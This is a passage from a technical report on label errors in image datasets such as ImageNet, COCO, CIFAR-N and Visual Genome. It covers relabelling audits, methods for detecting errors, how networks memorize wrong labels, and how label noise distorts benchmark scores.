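New labels change the scores of existing models. On COCO, the AP of Grounding DINO, a detector that takes class names as text, fell from 56.9 to 52.1, but the ranking of the six detectors stayed much the same. The ranking did change on KITTI. RT-DETR-L, which the researchers had trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3, while Grounding DINO, which they had not trained on those labels, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. RT-DETR-L had probably learned which objects KITTI's annotators leave out.

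### COCO labels in a yes-or-no test

*RePOPE* reports a much higher error rate for COCO's class labels than the detection audit does. Neuhaus and Hein checked POPE, a test that takes its answers from COCO. It covers 500 images, with three objects per image that COCO lists as present and three that it doesn't. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong, for example where an annotator had labelled parsley as broccoli or a scooter as a motorcycle, compared with 1.7% of the "no" answers.

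The two audits differ in what they count as a label. In the detection audit, each of COCO's 11,004 people is a separate label, and annotators rarely get a person wrong. POPE includes at most one question about a class per image, so classes that are easy to confuse carry more weight. Counting by image also hides omissions. If annotators labelled three carrots out of twenty, the detection audit counts 17 missing objects, but the answer to "Is there a carrot?" is still correct.

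Correcting the errors changed the models' ranking. InternVL2.5-26B had the best average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on the original answers but came tenth of 17 on the corrected ones.

### The 2026 relabelling of ImageNet

Each ImageNet photograph originally had one label, and a model's standard score is the share of photographs where its top answer matches that label. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, who relabelled all 50,000 validation images. The annotators worked through groups of related classes, discussed hard cases together, and could give an image several labels.

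About 12% of the original labels were wrong. Of the mislabelled images, 1,886 contain nothing from the 1,000 classes. Another 4,150 have valid labels, but the original is not one of them. Of all images, 33.3% have more than one valid label. Earlier relabelling projects put that share between 11% and 22%, so it depends on how thoroughly annotators look.

The researchers then scored models against the new labels, counting a prediction as correct if it matched any valid label. The table shows results for some of the models, and its last column gives the net gain as a share of each model's original errors.

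| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | +5.1 | 19% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | +6.1 | 21% |
| SigLIP | 84.9% | 87.9% | +3.0 | 20% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | +0.7 | 7% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | +0.05 | 1% |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are multimodal language models, which take images and text and answer in text. EfficientNet-L2 and EVA-02 are supervised classifiers, which learned from ImageNet's own training labels. The supervised models' fewer initial errors do not explain why they improved less. SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text, started at 85% accuracy and still lost a fifth of its errors, while EVA-02 lost almost none.

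Supervised models probably have an advantage on ImageNet's original labels because they have learned which label the dataset tends to use. One validation photograph shows a desk with a mouse, a keyboard and a phone, and its original label is "computer mouse". A language model that answers "computer keyboard" is right about the photograph but is marked wrong. A supervised model has seen many ImageNet photographs, so it is more likely to guess the original label. It also learns some of the labelling errors, and loses the points it gained from them when the labels are corrected.

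Figures from the partial relabelling by Kisel and colleagues support this. EVA-02 gained 5.7 points from images where only the corrected label matched its answer, and lost 5.8 points from images where only the original label did. GPT-4o gained 9.6 and lost 3.6. (On images with no valid class, that study counted any answer as right, which adds to every model's gains.)

Some of the language models' advantage may come from the relabelling. The annotators saw model predictions. In a second round of checks, which is still under way, the predictions come from multimodal language models. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may have nudged people towards certain labels.

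### Finding errors automatically

Auditing by hand is too slow for correcting a whole dataset, so researchers use models to pick out suspicious labels for people to review. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in a paper of that name. It works as follows:

1. Split the dataset into, say, five parts. Train a model on four and have it predict class probabilities for the fifth, then rotate until every image has probabilities from a model that never saw its label. Otherwise the model may simply have memorized the wrong label.
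2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives that class over the images labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold and take the most probable one. If it differs from the recorded label, flag the image.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for dogs and 0.6 for wolves. The method flags a photograph labelled "dog" that the model gives a 0.65 probability of being a wolf. It doesn't flag a photograph labelled "wolf" that the model gives a 0.7 probability of being a dog, because the model usually gives dogs a much higher probability than that. Flagging every image where the top prediction differs from the label would include both.

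The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. For example, annotators may often mistake leopards for jaguars but never for bathtubs. The assumption fails when errors depend on the particular image, for example because it is blurred. The method also does little to help with annotators' random choice between "has" and "with" in Visual Genome.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used test sets, and crowd workers confirmed 51% of the flags they reviewed. In ImageNet's validation set, 5,440 images were flagged and workers confirmed errors in 2,916, or 5.8% of the set. This is a lower bound because nobody reviewed the other 44,560 images. Volkov and colleagues later found about twice as many errors.

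Another group of methods tracks the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the recorded label. Networks tend to learn typical, correctly labelled examples first and fit wrong labels later. Suppose a model gives a correct label probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 at four points in training, and a wrong label 0.1, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.6. The losses at the last point are 0.11 and 0.51, but the averages over all four points are 0.66 and 1.75, which separate the two labels much more clearly.

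*An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) uses six features to describe the loss sequence, including its average over all of training and over the first few epochs (passes through the data). Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, instead track the model's uncertainty, which falls steadily for correct labels and stays fairly high for wrong ones.

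In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to video. They save the model after each epoch, run every saved version on videos not used in training, and average each frame's loss across the versions. On surgical videos with some segments deliberately mislabelled, a mislabelled frame had a higher average loss than a correctly labelled one about 92% of the time. They warn that a high loss doesn't prove a label is wrong, since rare or ambiguous scenes also produce high losses.

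### Why detectors struggle with real errors

Tests often use planted errors because the tester knows where every one is, but real errors are harder to find. Penquitt and colleagues used their reference labels to test three published methods for finding errors in object detection datasets: ObjectLab, MetaDetect and a loss-based method. For comparison, they also took the detections that matched no original label and ranked them by the detector's confidence.

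The simple ranking did best on all four datasets. On COCO its best F1 score was 43.5%, against 31.1% for MetaDetect, 30.8% for ObjectLab and 19.2% for the loss-based method, which ran on a different detector. It still found only about half of the errors, and 62% of its flags were false alarms. Reviewing every unmatched detection would have caught 98% of the errors, but only about 2% of those detections pointed to a real error.

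Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones, for two reasons. First, researchers often create them by changing or deleting labels at random, so many fall on large, clear objects that a detector recognises with confidence. Real omissions are mostly small, partly hidden or crowded objects, which are also hard for detectors. Second, real errors can follow shared labelling habits. A model trained on labels with the same habit will predict the same wrong label, so a method that looks for disagreement between the model and the label will miss the error.

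*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) compares methods on the assumption that someone relabels every flagged error correctly, but acknowledges that in practice relabelling can leave errors in place or add new ones.

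## How a network comes to fit wrong labels

A neural network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the network gives an image's recorded label a probability of p, the loss on that image is −ln p, and the image pulls up the network's score for that label with a strength of 1 − p. A wrong label with a probability of 0.01 therefore pulls with a strength of 0.99, as hard as 99 correct labels that each have a probability of 0.99 and pull with a strength of 0.01.

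Suppose 1,000 training photographs show men riding bikes, and annotators labelled 900 of them "riding" and 100 "on", with no pattern to the choice. A network that could use only what the photographs have in common would have to make the same prediction for all of them. It would settle on probabilities of 0.9 for "riding" and 0.1 for "on", where the 900 "riding" labels push the prediction one way as strongly as the 100 "on" labels push it the other (900 × 0.1 = 100 × 0.9 = 90). The average loss would then be 0.33, the lowest the network could reach using only the shared features.

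But each photograph also has unique details. One of the 100 has a brick wall behind the man, and no other photograph has that wall. Nothing opposes this photograph's pull of 0.9 on the parameters that respond to the wall, so they change a little at every step until the network answers "on" whenever the wall appears. A photograph labelled "riding" also pulls on the parameters that respond to its own details, but only with a strength of 0.1.

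The same arithmetic suggests why the shared pattern usually comes first. At the start, when the network gives both words a probability of 0.5, the 900 photographs pull towards "riding" with a total strength of 450 and the other 100 pull the other way with 50. The net pull on the shared features is 400, while the pull on the brick wall is 0.5. (This assumes that the network responds about as strongly to walls as to bikes.)

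### The random-label experiments

Large networks can memorize a great many details of individual training images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and changed nothing else about the training. One network with about 1.6 million parameters got 100% of the random training labels right but only 9.78% of the test labels, about the 10% expected from guessing. The same network trained on the true labels also got 100% on the training set, and 85.75% on the test set.

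On ImageNet, a larger network reproduced 95.20% of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. It still reproduced about 90% of them with the usual safeguards against overfitting, including weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training).

Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, and test error rose steadily with the noise until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. They proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, where n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, that is about 103,000 parameters, a small fraction of the number in the networks they tested.

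A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything useful. This doesn't mean that networks memorize everything when the labels are mostly right. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained 100 networks for one epoch each, from different random starting points. On real data, the networks classified many images correctly almost every time or incorrectly almost every time, which suggests that some images fit simple patterns and others don't. When the images consisted of random pixels, the differences in how often they were classified correctly were no larger than chance would produce.

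They then randomized 20% to 80% of the labels. Accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before training accuracy became high, then fell as the network fit the wrong labels. Over the same period, tiny pixel changes altered the predicted class of more and more validation images, a sign that the network was drawing more complicated boundaries between classes. Dropout made the network fit random labels more slowly, with little loss of accuracy on real ones.

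### Theory of the early and late stages

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that this sequence occurs in a simplified setting. A two-layer network trains on artificial images, some of whose labels have been flipped at random. Each image combines a pattern that depends on its true class with a random pattern found in no other training image. Early in training, the network fits every correctly labelled image and predicts the true class of every mislabelled one. Later, as the training loss approaches zero, the random pattern outweighs the class pattern in a fixed share of the mislabelled images, and the network switches to predicting their recorded labels.

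The proof adds up the pulls on each weight, as in the bike example. The weight on the class pattern grows with the pulls from correct labels minus the pulls from wrong ones, while nothing offsets the pull on a pattern that appears in only one image.

Once the late stage is complete, the test error is at least half the flip rate, so at least 10% if 20% of the labels in each class are wrong. This bound depends on each test image containing the random pattern from a training image, with fresh noise of the same strength added. What remains of the pattern can still trigger the memorized label. Real photographs sometimes share backgrounds, but probably less often than these test images do.

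The researchers found a similar pattern in photographs. They trained a VGG network, a standard design for classifying images, on CIFAR-10's airplanes and automobiles with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the flipped labels fell at first, then rose to 100%. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network's answers showed wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, and scattered bits of background at epochs 81 and 121. Both the theory and this test cover only random flips.

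The late stage does more harm when the shared pattern is weak compared with the details. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a similar two-part model in which all the labels are correct. If the shared pattern is strong, the network learns it before it memorizes details, and it does well on new images even after fitting the training set completely. If the pattern is weak, a network trained with ordinary gradient descent fits the training set through the details alone and is wrong on at least 24% of new images, compared with 50% for guessing.

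They also found a case where wrong labels help. If the software flips a new, small random share of the labels at every step, the network learns even the weak pattern. A permanently wrong label pulls the image's details in the same direction in every epoch, so the effect builds up. A flip that lasts for one step doesn't build up this way, and it also disrupts the memorizing of correct labels.

### An exception to the usual order

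Networks don't always fit correct labels before wrong ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. They gave some of the training sums random wrong answers. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones. The same happened with a three-layer network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

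Liu and Lu attribute this to full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole training set and a wrong label can affect the weights more than a correct one. Most image models train on small batches. The task probably matters as well. Networks usually learn the rule of modular addition late, so at first they have to fit the right answers one by one too. That doesn't explain the result on MNIST, where simple shared patterns are easy to find.

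Networks can also learn the correct pattern before they fit wrong labels in arithmetic. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the training answers wrong. After 4,000 steps, the networks gave the correct sum for nearly all the training examples that had wrong answers. They began to switch to the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

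The previous section described methods that look for label errors by tracking the loss. These methods depend on the network fitting wrong labels later than correct ones, so they are less reliable when it does not.

### The memorization score

A training curve shows when a network fits wrong labels but not which examples it has memorized. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines an example's memorization score as the probability that a model gives the example its recorded label when the training set includes it, minus that probability when the training set leaves it out. The probabilities account for chance in training, such as the random starting values of the parameters.

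The table gives invented figures for five photographs. Each percentage is the share of, say, 100 trained models that give the recorded label.

| Photograph and recorded label | Trained with it | Trained without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man riding a bike, "riding" | 99% | 97% | 0.02 |
| Man riding a bike, "on", where most similar photographs say "riding" | 96% | 8% | 0.88 |
| Man riding a penny-farthing, "riding", the only one in the dataset | 95% | 35% | 0.60 |
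| Bike leaning against a wall, "on", as annotators nearly always write | 98% | 93% | 0.05 |
| Man riding a bike, "under", a slip the models never manage to fit | 4% | 1% | 0.03 |

The score alone isn't enough to tell whether a label is correct. The penny-farthing's label is correct but scores high. The vague "on" for the leaning bike scores low because the models learn it from other photographs and would give it anyway, and "under" scores low because they never learn it at all.

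Feldman showed that the average memorization score over a training set equals, in expectation, the generalization gap. If 100 of 1,000 images score 0.88 and the other 900 score 0.02, the average is 0.106, so the expected gap is about 10.6 percentage points.

Computing the score directly would mean retraining many times without each image. For 50,000 images and an error of about 0.1 per score, that takes around five million training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) avoided this by training 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a different random 70% of the images. Each image was in the training set for about 1,400 networks and left out for about 600. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its score.

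About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Visual inspection showed a mixture of unusual and mislabeled images. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. The memorized images were therefore more useful than average, even though some were mislabeled.

Feldman argues that networks fit wrong labels because datasets contain many rare kinds of image, some of which appear only once. If a training set has one image of a penny-farthing, there is no way to know whether more will appear later, but memorizing its label helps if they do and does little harm if they don't. A network that memorizes such one-off images will also memorize the ones with wrong labels, because the training set has no other evidence about what they show. In a mathematical example with 50,000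 images drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies vary widely, about 17% of the images are the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

This argument justifies memorizing a label only when similar images are scarce. If a mislabelled image has many similar images with correct labels, the network could infer the right label from them, and Feldman notes that memorizing the wrong one is then unnecessary and can do harm. The inconsistent labels for men on bikes are an example, since VG150 has more than 6,000 "riding" relationships to learn from. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorizing errors can lower performance when the noise rate is high.

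### How human errors differ from artificial ones

Most of the experiments so far used labels that software had altered at random. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) collected real mistakes by paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The relabeled sets are called CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

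Wei and colleagues had three workers label each CIFAR-10 image and paid 3 cents per ten images. All three workers agreed on 60% of the images. About 18% of the labels in each single set differed from CIFAR-10's original labels, and taking a majority vote reduced this to 9.03%. They also built a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one, and 40.21% of its labels are wrong. For CIFAR-100N, one worker per image chose a broad group and then a class within it. The workers got 25.60% of the groups and 40.20% of the classes wrong.

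CIFAR-100's images are so small that similar classes are easy to confuse, and workers mixed up snakes and worms about 20% of the time. Some of the errors are debatable. A photograph of a man holding a flatfish is labeled "flatfish", so a worker who wrote "man" counts as wrong.

To compare human and artificial errors, Wei and colleagues generated artificial labels with the same rates of confusion between classes. If workers had labelled 10% of the deer images as horses, they relabelled a random 10% of the deer images as horses. They then trained the same type of network on each set of labels and tested it on correctly labelled images.

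| Label set | Noise rate | Test accuracy, correct labels | Test accuracy, artificial errors | Test accuracy, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 9.03% | 92.9% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker per image | 17.23% | 92.9% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.21% | 92.9% | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.20% | 76.7% | 56.7% | 55.5% |

On CIFAR-10, human errors at a noise rate of 9% did almost as much damage as artificial errors at 40%. The two kinds of error differed in which images had the wrong labels. Within each class, human errors varied between groups of similar-looking images, whereas artificial errors were spread evenly.

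The difference between human and artificial label errors nearly disappears on CIFAR-100N. Perhaps with 100 classes, knowing which classes people confuse captures most of the pattern in their errors. The difference also depends on the training method. Several methods designed for noisy labels did about as well on human errors as on artificial ones, and one of them, ELR, did slightly better on the human errors in CIFAR-10N.

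Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, used memorization scores to study why networks fit wrong labels. They took one worker's label per image from CIFAR-10N and trained 1,500 networks, each time leaving out a different random 30% of a group made up of all the wrong labels and an equal number of correct ones. They repeated this with artificial errors.

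They expected low scores to be more common among human errors, on the theory that networks learn these errors as patterns and don't need to memorize them. But low scores were more common among artificial errors. Many artificial errors scored low because the networks never fitted the label, even when they trained on it, so both probabilities behind the score were low. Human errors more often had both probabilities above 0.6, so most networks gave the image its wrong label even without training on it.

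These errors cluster among images that look alike. One tight group contains deer that workers labelled as horses, though Lim and colleagues note that some of these animals look more like moose. Another contains airplanes labelled as ships or birds. In this report's terms, such errors are shared labelling habits, and a network can learn them the same way it learns what a truck looks like.

Lim and colleagues then generated artificial errors in tight clusters of similar images and compared them with errors placed near the boundary between classes. At a 35% noise rate on CIFAR-10, every training method they tested scored 4.5 to 9.0 points lower with the clustered errors.

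### Why errors on ambiguous images are fitted sooner

Wei and colleagues also tracked how quickly the networks became more than 95% confident about their training images. Networks trained on human labels memorized images more readily, which they attributed to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images.

A network can fit a plausible wrong label with a much smaller change in its scores than an implausible one. Suppose that, before memorizing anything, it gives a blurred photograph of a deer a probability of 0.55 for "deer" and 0.40 for "horse". If a worker labelled the image "horse", the network has to use details of that image to raise the score of "horse" relative to "deer" by more than ln(0.55/0.40), or 0.32, before it predicts "horse". If software assigned the label "truck", to which the network gives a probability of 0.001, the increase has to be more than ln(0.55/0.001),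 or 6.3, about 20 times as much. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the labelled class's score is larger in magnitude for "truck", 0.999 against 0.60, but that is only about 1.7 times as large.

Similar images with the same wrong label can speed this up further. If workers labelled several blurred deer as horses, training on each photograph adjusts the same features, so the network can fit them together without relying on a separate detail for each. It will then probably label new photographs of blurred deer as horses too.

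The calculation suggests that the choice between "on" and "riding" in Visual Genome is easy to memorize. A network already gives both words a substantial probability for any man on a bike, so a small detail is enough to change which one it predicts. But none of these experiments measured memorization in scene graphs.

### When memorization does little harm

Some networks memorize wrong labels and still do well on new examples. In the four-digit addition experiment, the networks eventually reproduced nearly all the wrong training answers while getting nearly all the validation sums right. Du and colleagues found the same in a task that combined two facts, such as who Adam's mentor is and whom that mentor has a crush on.

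Du and colleagues then examined the addition network one layer at a time. On training sums with wrong recorded answers, layer 2 pointed to the correct first digit about 50% of the time and to the recorded wrong one about 10% of the time. By layer 3, the figures were roughly 0% and 100%. The network was still computing the right answer, then replacing it late in the computation. The noise rate was only 5%, with similar results at 2% and 10%. Du and colleagues acknowledge that performance on new examples would collapse if the noise rate were high enough.

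Liu and Lu trained networks on modular addition with up to 80% of the answers wrong. At that level the networks did poorly on new sums, but their weights still contained the rule. The known solution to modular addition uses repeating, wave-like patterns, so the researchers kept only the strongest wave in each unit of the network and discarded the rest. The stripped-down network was almost perfect on new sums, while the discarded part mostly reproduced the wrong answers. This method requires knowing what form the solution takes. A more general way of separating the two parts without that knowledge helped less.

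Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) ran the closest test on images in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*. They randomized 20% or more of the labels in several image sets, including CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Memorization did do harm here, since test accuracy peaked early and then fell. But a simple classifier built on the network's inner layers, using the same corrupted labels, usually lost less accuracy. In many cases, editing the network's final weights recovered part of the lost accuracy without further training.

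None of these three studies used human errors, and there is good reason to doubt that their results fully apply to human labels. Du and colleagues made every digit of a wrong answer differ from the correct digit, so no faulty method of adding could produce it. If the wrong answers had come from people who forgot to carry, the errors would have followed a rule that the network could have applied to new sums.

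The same contrast appears on the photographs in CIFAR-10. Artificial errors at a 9% rate lowered the network's test accuracy by 0.8 points, while human errors at the same rate lowered it by 5.2. Some of that loss is avoidable. Divide-Mix, which treats suspicious labels as missing and has two networks check each other, reached 95.2% test accuracy when trained on the labels from one worker per image, against 95.4% when trained on the correct labels. On CIFAR-100N the gap was wider, at 71.1% against 76.9%.

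## Why a training gain shrinks on held-out images

A network that fits wrong labels raises its training score without recognising anything new. Let c be the share of correctly labelled training images for which the model gives the recorded label, and m the same share among the wrongly labelled ones. With a noise rate of ε, training accuracy is

(1 − ε)c + εm

Suppose the share of wrong labels, ε, is 0.2 and the model fits 98% of the correct labels throughout. Early in training it fits 10% of the wrong labels, so its training accuracy is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 80.4%. Later it fits 90% of them and its training accuracy is 96.4%. The 16-point gain comes entirely from fitting annotators' errors. Suppose also that the model gives the true class for every wrongly labelled image whose label it hasn't fitted. Its accuracy on the same images, measured against careful labels, would then fall from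 96.4% to 80.4%.

If a fraction ε of the training labels are wrong, fitting them can add at most ε to the training score. For example, if 5% of the labels are wrong and the score rises by 15 points, at least 10 of those points come from something else, such as learning the shared patterns better or memorizing correct labels on unusual images.

### What wrong validation labels do to a real gain

Validation labels contain errors too, and these hide part of any real improvement. Take a model that gives the true class for a share a of new images, chosen from K classes. It can match the recorded label in two ways. Either the model and the label are both right, which happens with probability a(1 − ε), or both are wrong and happen to agree. If the annotators' errors fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes and have nothing to do with the model's mistakes, the second case has probability (1 − a)ε/(K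 − 1). The measured accuracy is therefore

a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε/(K − 1)

The table applies this to ten classes.

| True accuracy | Measured, 5% wrong labels | Measured, 20% wrong labels | Measured, 40% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.6% | 72.2% | 54.4% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 76.1% | 57.2% |
| 100% | 95% | 80% | 60% |

Each one-point gain in true accuracy raises the measured score by 1 − εK/(K − 1) points, where ε is the fraction of wrong labels and K is the number of classes. With 20% wrong labels, the measured gain is 0.78 points for ten classes and 0.6 for two. It is smaller for two classes because a wrong answer always matches a wrong label. The measured gain reaches zero at ε = (K − 1)/K, when the labels are no better than random.

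The bottom row shows the accuracy of a perfect model, 1 − ε. This is a ceiling only if the label errors are unpredictable. Volkov and colleagues count about 12% of ImageNet's original validation labels as wrong, so a perfect model would score about 88%. EVA-02 scores higher on the same labels, so if the count is right, EVA-02 must match some of the wrong ones.

A model can also score low on noisy test labels when its true accuracy is high. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) analyses an ideal classifier trained on labels whose errors are spread evenly across classes. With K classes, its accuracy on correct labels stays high until the noise rate approaches (K − 1)/K, which is 99.9% for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its accuracy on noisy test labels falls at much lower noise rates. Real networks have limited data and memorize some of the errors, so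 they lose true accuracy at lower noise rates than the ideal classifier does.

### Putting the two effects together

The second formula is the first one applied to images the model has never seen. On those images it matches a share a of the correct labels and a share (1 − a)/(K − 1) of the wrong ones. Training raises these shares to c and m on the training images, so the generalization gap is

(1 − ε)(c − a) + ε(m − (1 − a)/(K − 1))

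The first term comes from correct labels that the model fits only because they were in the training set, and the second comes from wrong labels. With ε = 0.2, K = 10, c = 0.98, m = 0.90 and a = 0.90, the model scores 96.4% in training and 72.2% in validation. Wrong labels account for 17.8 points of the 24.2-point gap, and memorized correct labels account for 6.4.

If the training and validation labels are equally noisy, wrong validation labels alone do not make the validation gain smaller than the training gain. Label noise reduces the gain from a real improvement equally on both sets. Any extra gain on the training set has to come from memorizing the training data.

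In the VG150 example from the first section, Recall@50 rose by 15 points in training and 3 in validation. For a rough estimate, we can treat recall as accuracy and assume the model went from fitting 10% of the wrong labels to fitting 90%. Wrong labels would then explain the whole 12-point difference at a noise rate of 15%, but only 4 points at a noise rate of 5%.

*Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) assumes that a network that has fitted every training label makes the same kinds of errors on new images as the annotators, at the same rate. Its true accuracy a is then 1 − ε, and its measured accuracy is (1 − ε)² + ε²/(K − 1), or 64.4% in the ten-class example. *TrustNet* (2020) derives nearly the same expression, with a second term that depends on how common the other classes are. The 2019 paper reports that its formula fits Zhang and colleagues'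 results with partly randomized labels, and proposes using it to estimate a dataset's noise rate from a test score.

That estimate can be too low. Wei and colleagues trained a network on labels with 17.2% artificial errors, and it still got 91.0% of correctly labelled test images right, compared with the 82.8% that the assumption implies. On test labels with 17.2% evenly spread errors, the network would score about 75.5%, and the 2019 formula would then give a noise rate of about 13%.

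### Whether a shrunken gain exceeds sampling error

An accuracy of p on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The VG150 validation set usually has 5,000 images. At that size, a score of 72.2% has a standard error of 0.63 points, so a rise to 76.1% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Smaller gains are harder to detect. Suppose one model's true accuracy is one point higher than another's, and exactly one of the two is right on 10% of the images. With perfect labels, the expected gain on 5,000 images is 1.0 point with a 95% margin of 0.9, so the interval excludes zero. With 20% wrong labels, the expected gain falls to 0.78 with a margin of 0.79, so the interval just includes zero. Making up for the wrong labels would take about 6,800 images.

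Recall@K averaged over images has a standard error of at most 0.71 points on 5,000 images, because each image contributes a value between 0 and 1. The 3-point validation gain in the VG150 example is therefore probably real. Mean Recall@K is much less stable for rare predicates. If a predicate has 20 labelled cases in the validation set, one match changes its recall by 5 points and the mean over 50 predicates by 0.1 points.

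### Where the second formula fails

The formula assumes that label errors fall evenly across all classes and images. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that if they do, and ε is below (K − 1)/K, whichever of two models is better on correct labels also has the higher expected score on noisy labels, whatever the images. It also proves that no other kind of noise in which every wrong label is still one of the K classes gives this guarantee.

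Label noise can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a dataset has images of 500 deer and 500 horses, and annotators labelled 40% of the deer "horse" but made no mistakes on the horses. Model A recognises every deer and 450 horses, so it is right on 95% of the images. Model B recognises 400 deer and every horse, so it is right on 90%. If the mislabelled deer are a random selection, model A matches about 750 labels and model B about 780, so model B scores about three percentage points higher.

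Human labelling errors can be so lopsided that the most common label for a class is wrong. This happened for streetcars, shrews and pine trees when workers relabelled CIFAR-100 for Wei and colleagues. On validation labels made this way, a model would score lower if it learned to recognise streetcars.

Label errors also cluster on difficult images, where a better model often makes its gains. If half the labels are wrong on the images where a new model improves, a true gain of 5 points adds only 2.2 points to the measured score on a ten-class task, even if 20% of labels in the whole set are wrong.

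Missing labels can move AP in either direction. *Impact of Data Quality on Deep Neural Network Training* (2020) reports an experiment that left only one labelled object in each Pascal VOC annotation file, for both training and testing. The detector scored 53.7 on those labels and 83.3 on the fuller ones, because the reduced labels turned many correct detections into false alarms. Missing labels in COCO have the opposite effect, because detectors tend to miss many of the same objects as the annotators. Grounding DINO's AP fell when Penquitt and colleagues added the missing objects, so the incomplete labels had inflated its score.

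Errors that training and validation labels share can also raise the validation score. In a 2020 experiment that shifted every box by 20 pixels in both sets, the detector scored 68.1 on the shifted boxes and 56.8 on the correct ones.

The formula also fails for Recall@K, because a model gets K attempts per image. Some evaluations accept only one predicate for each pair of objects. Others, which papers call "no graph constraint", accept several, so a model can list both "man on bike" and "man riding bike" and match whichever the annotator wrote. Inconsistent wording lowers the score less under that rule, and 1 − ε is no longer the maximum, although the extra guesses use up places in the top K.

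### Published scores on Visual Genome

The evidence that label noise shrinks held-out gains on Visual Genome is indirect. Researchers rarely publish a model's training score with its held-out score, and the published results don't separate the effects of label noise from those of rare classes and small samples. Papers do report held-out scores in detail. For example, *Modular Diffusion Models for Structured Visual Recognition* (2026) reports recall, mean recall, a combination of the two, and separate figures for frequent, moderately common and rare predicates.

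Knyazev, de Vries and colleagues (2020) come closest to measuring overfitting on relationships, in *Generative Compositional Augmentations for Scene Graph Prediction*. They trained a standard model on VG150, then trained it again with twice as many updates. The table gives held-out scores for two tasks. In predicate classification, the model receives the correct boxes and object names and predicts only the predicates. In scene graph classification, it receives only the boxes. Zero-shot recall counts only combinations of subject, predicate and object that never occur in the training set.

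| Held-out score | Usual training | Twice the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate classification, Recall@50 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Predicate classification, zero-shot recall | 28.1 | 25.8 |
| Predicate classification, mean recall | 33.7 | 35.1 |
| Scene graph classification, Recall@100 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Scene graph classification, zero-shot recall | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Scene graph classification, mean recall | 27.8 | 27.8 |

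Knyazev and colleagues interpret the falls with longer training as the start of overfitting. Part of the change could instead be a shift towards rarer predicates, since mean recall rose slightly in the first task. The researchers produced a similar trade-off without retraining by dividing each predicate's score by its frequency in the training set, which raised mean recall in predicate classification from 15.7 to 22.1 and lowered ordinary recall from 62.3 to 56.9. But this adjustment also tended to raise zero-shot recall, whereas longer training lowered it, which favours overfitting as the explanation.

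The experiment doesn't show whether the model overfitted to wrong labels or to the combinations of objects and relationships in the training set. Only 3% of all possible combinations occur there, and the best zero-shot recall published at the time was 4.5%, compared with 41% for all combinations. A model could lose recall on new images by memorizing that people stand on surfboards and cups stand on tables, even if every label were correct. Telling the two causes apart would require knowing which training labels were wrong.

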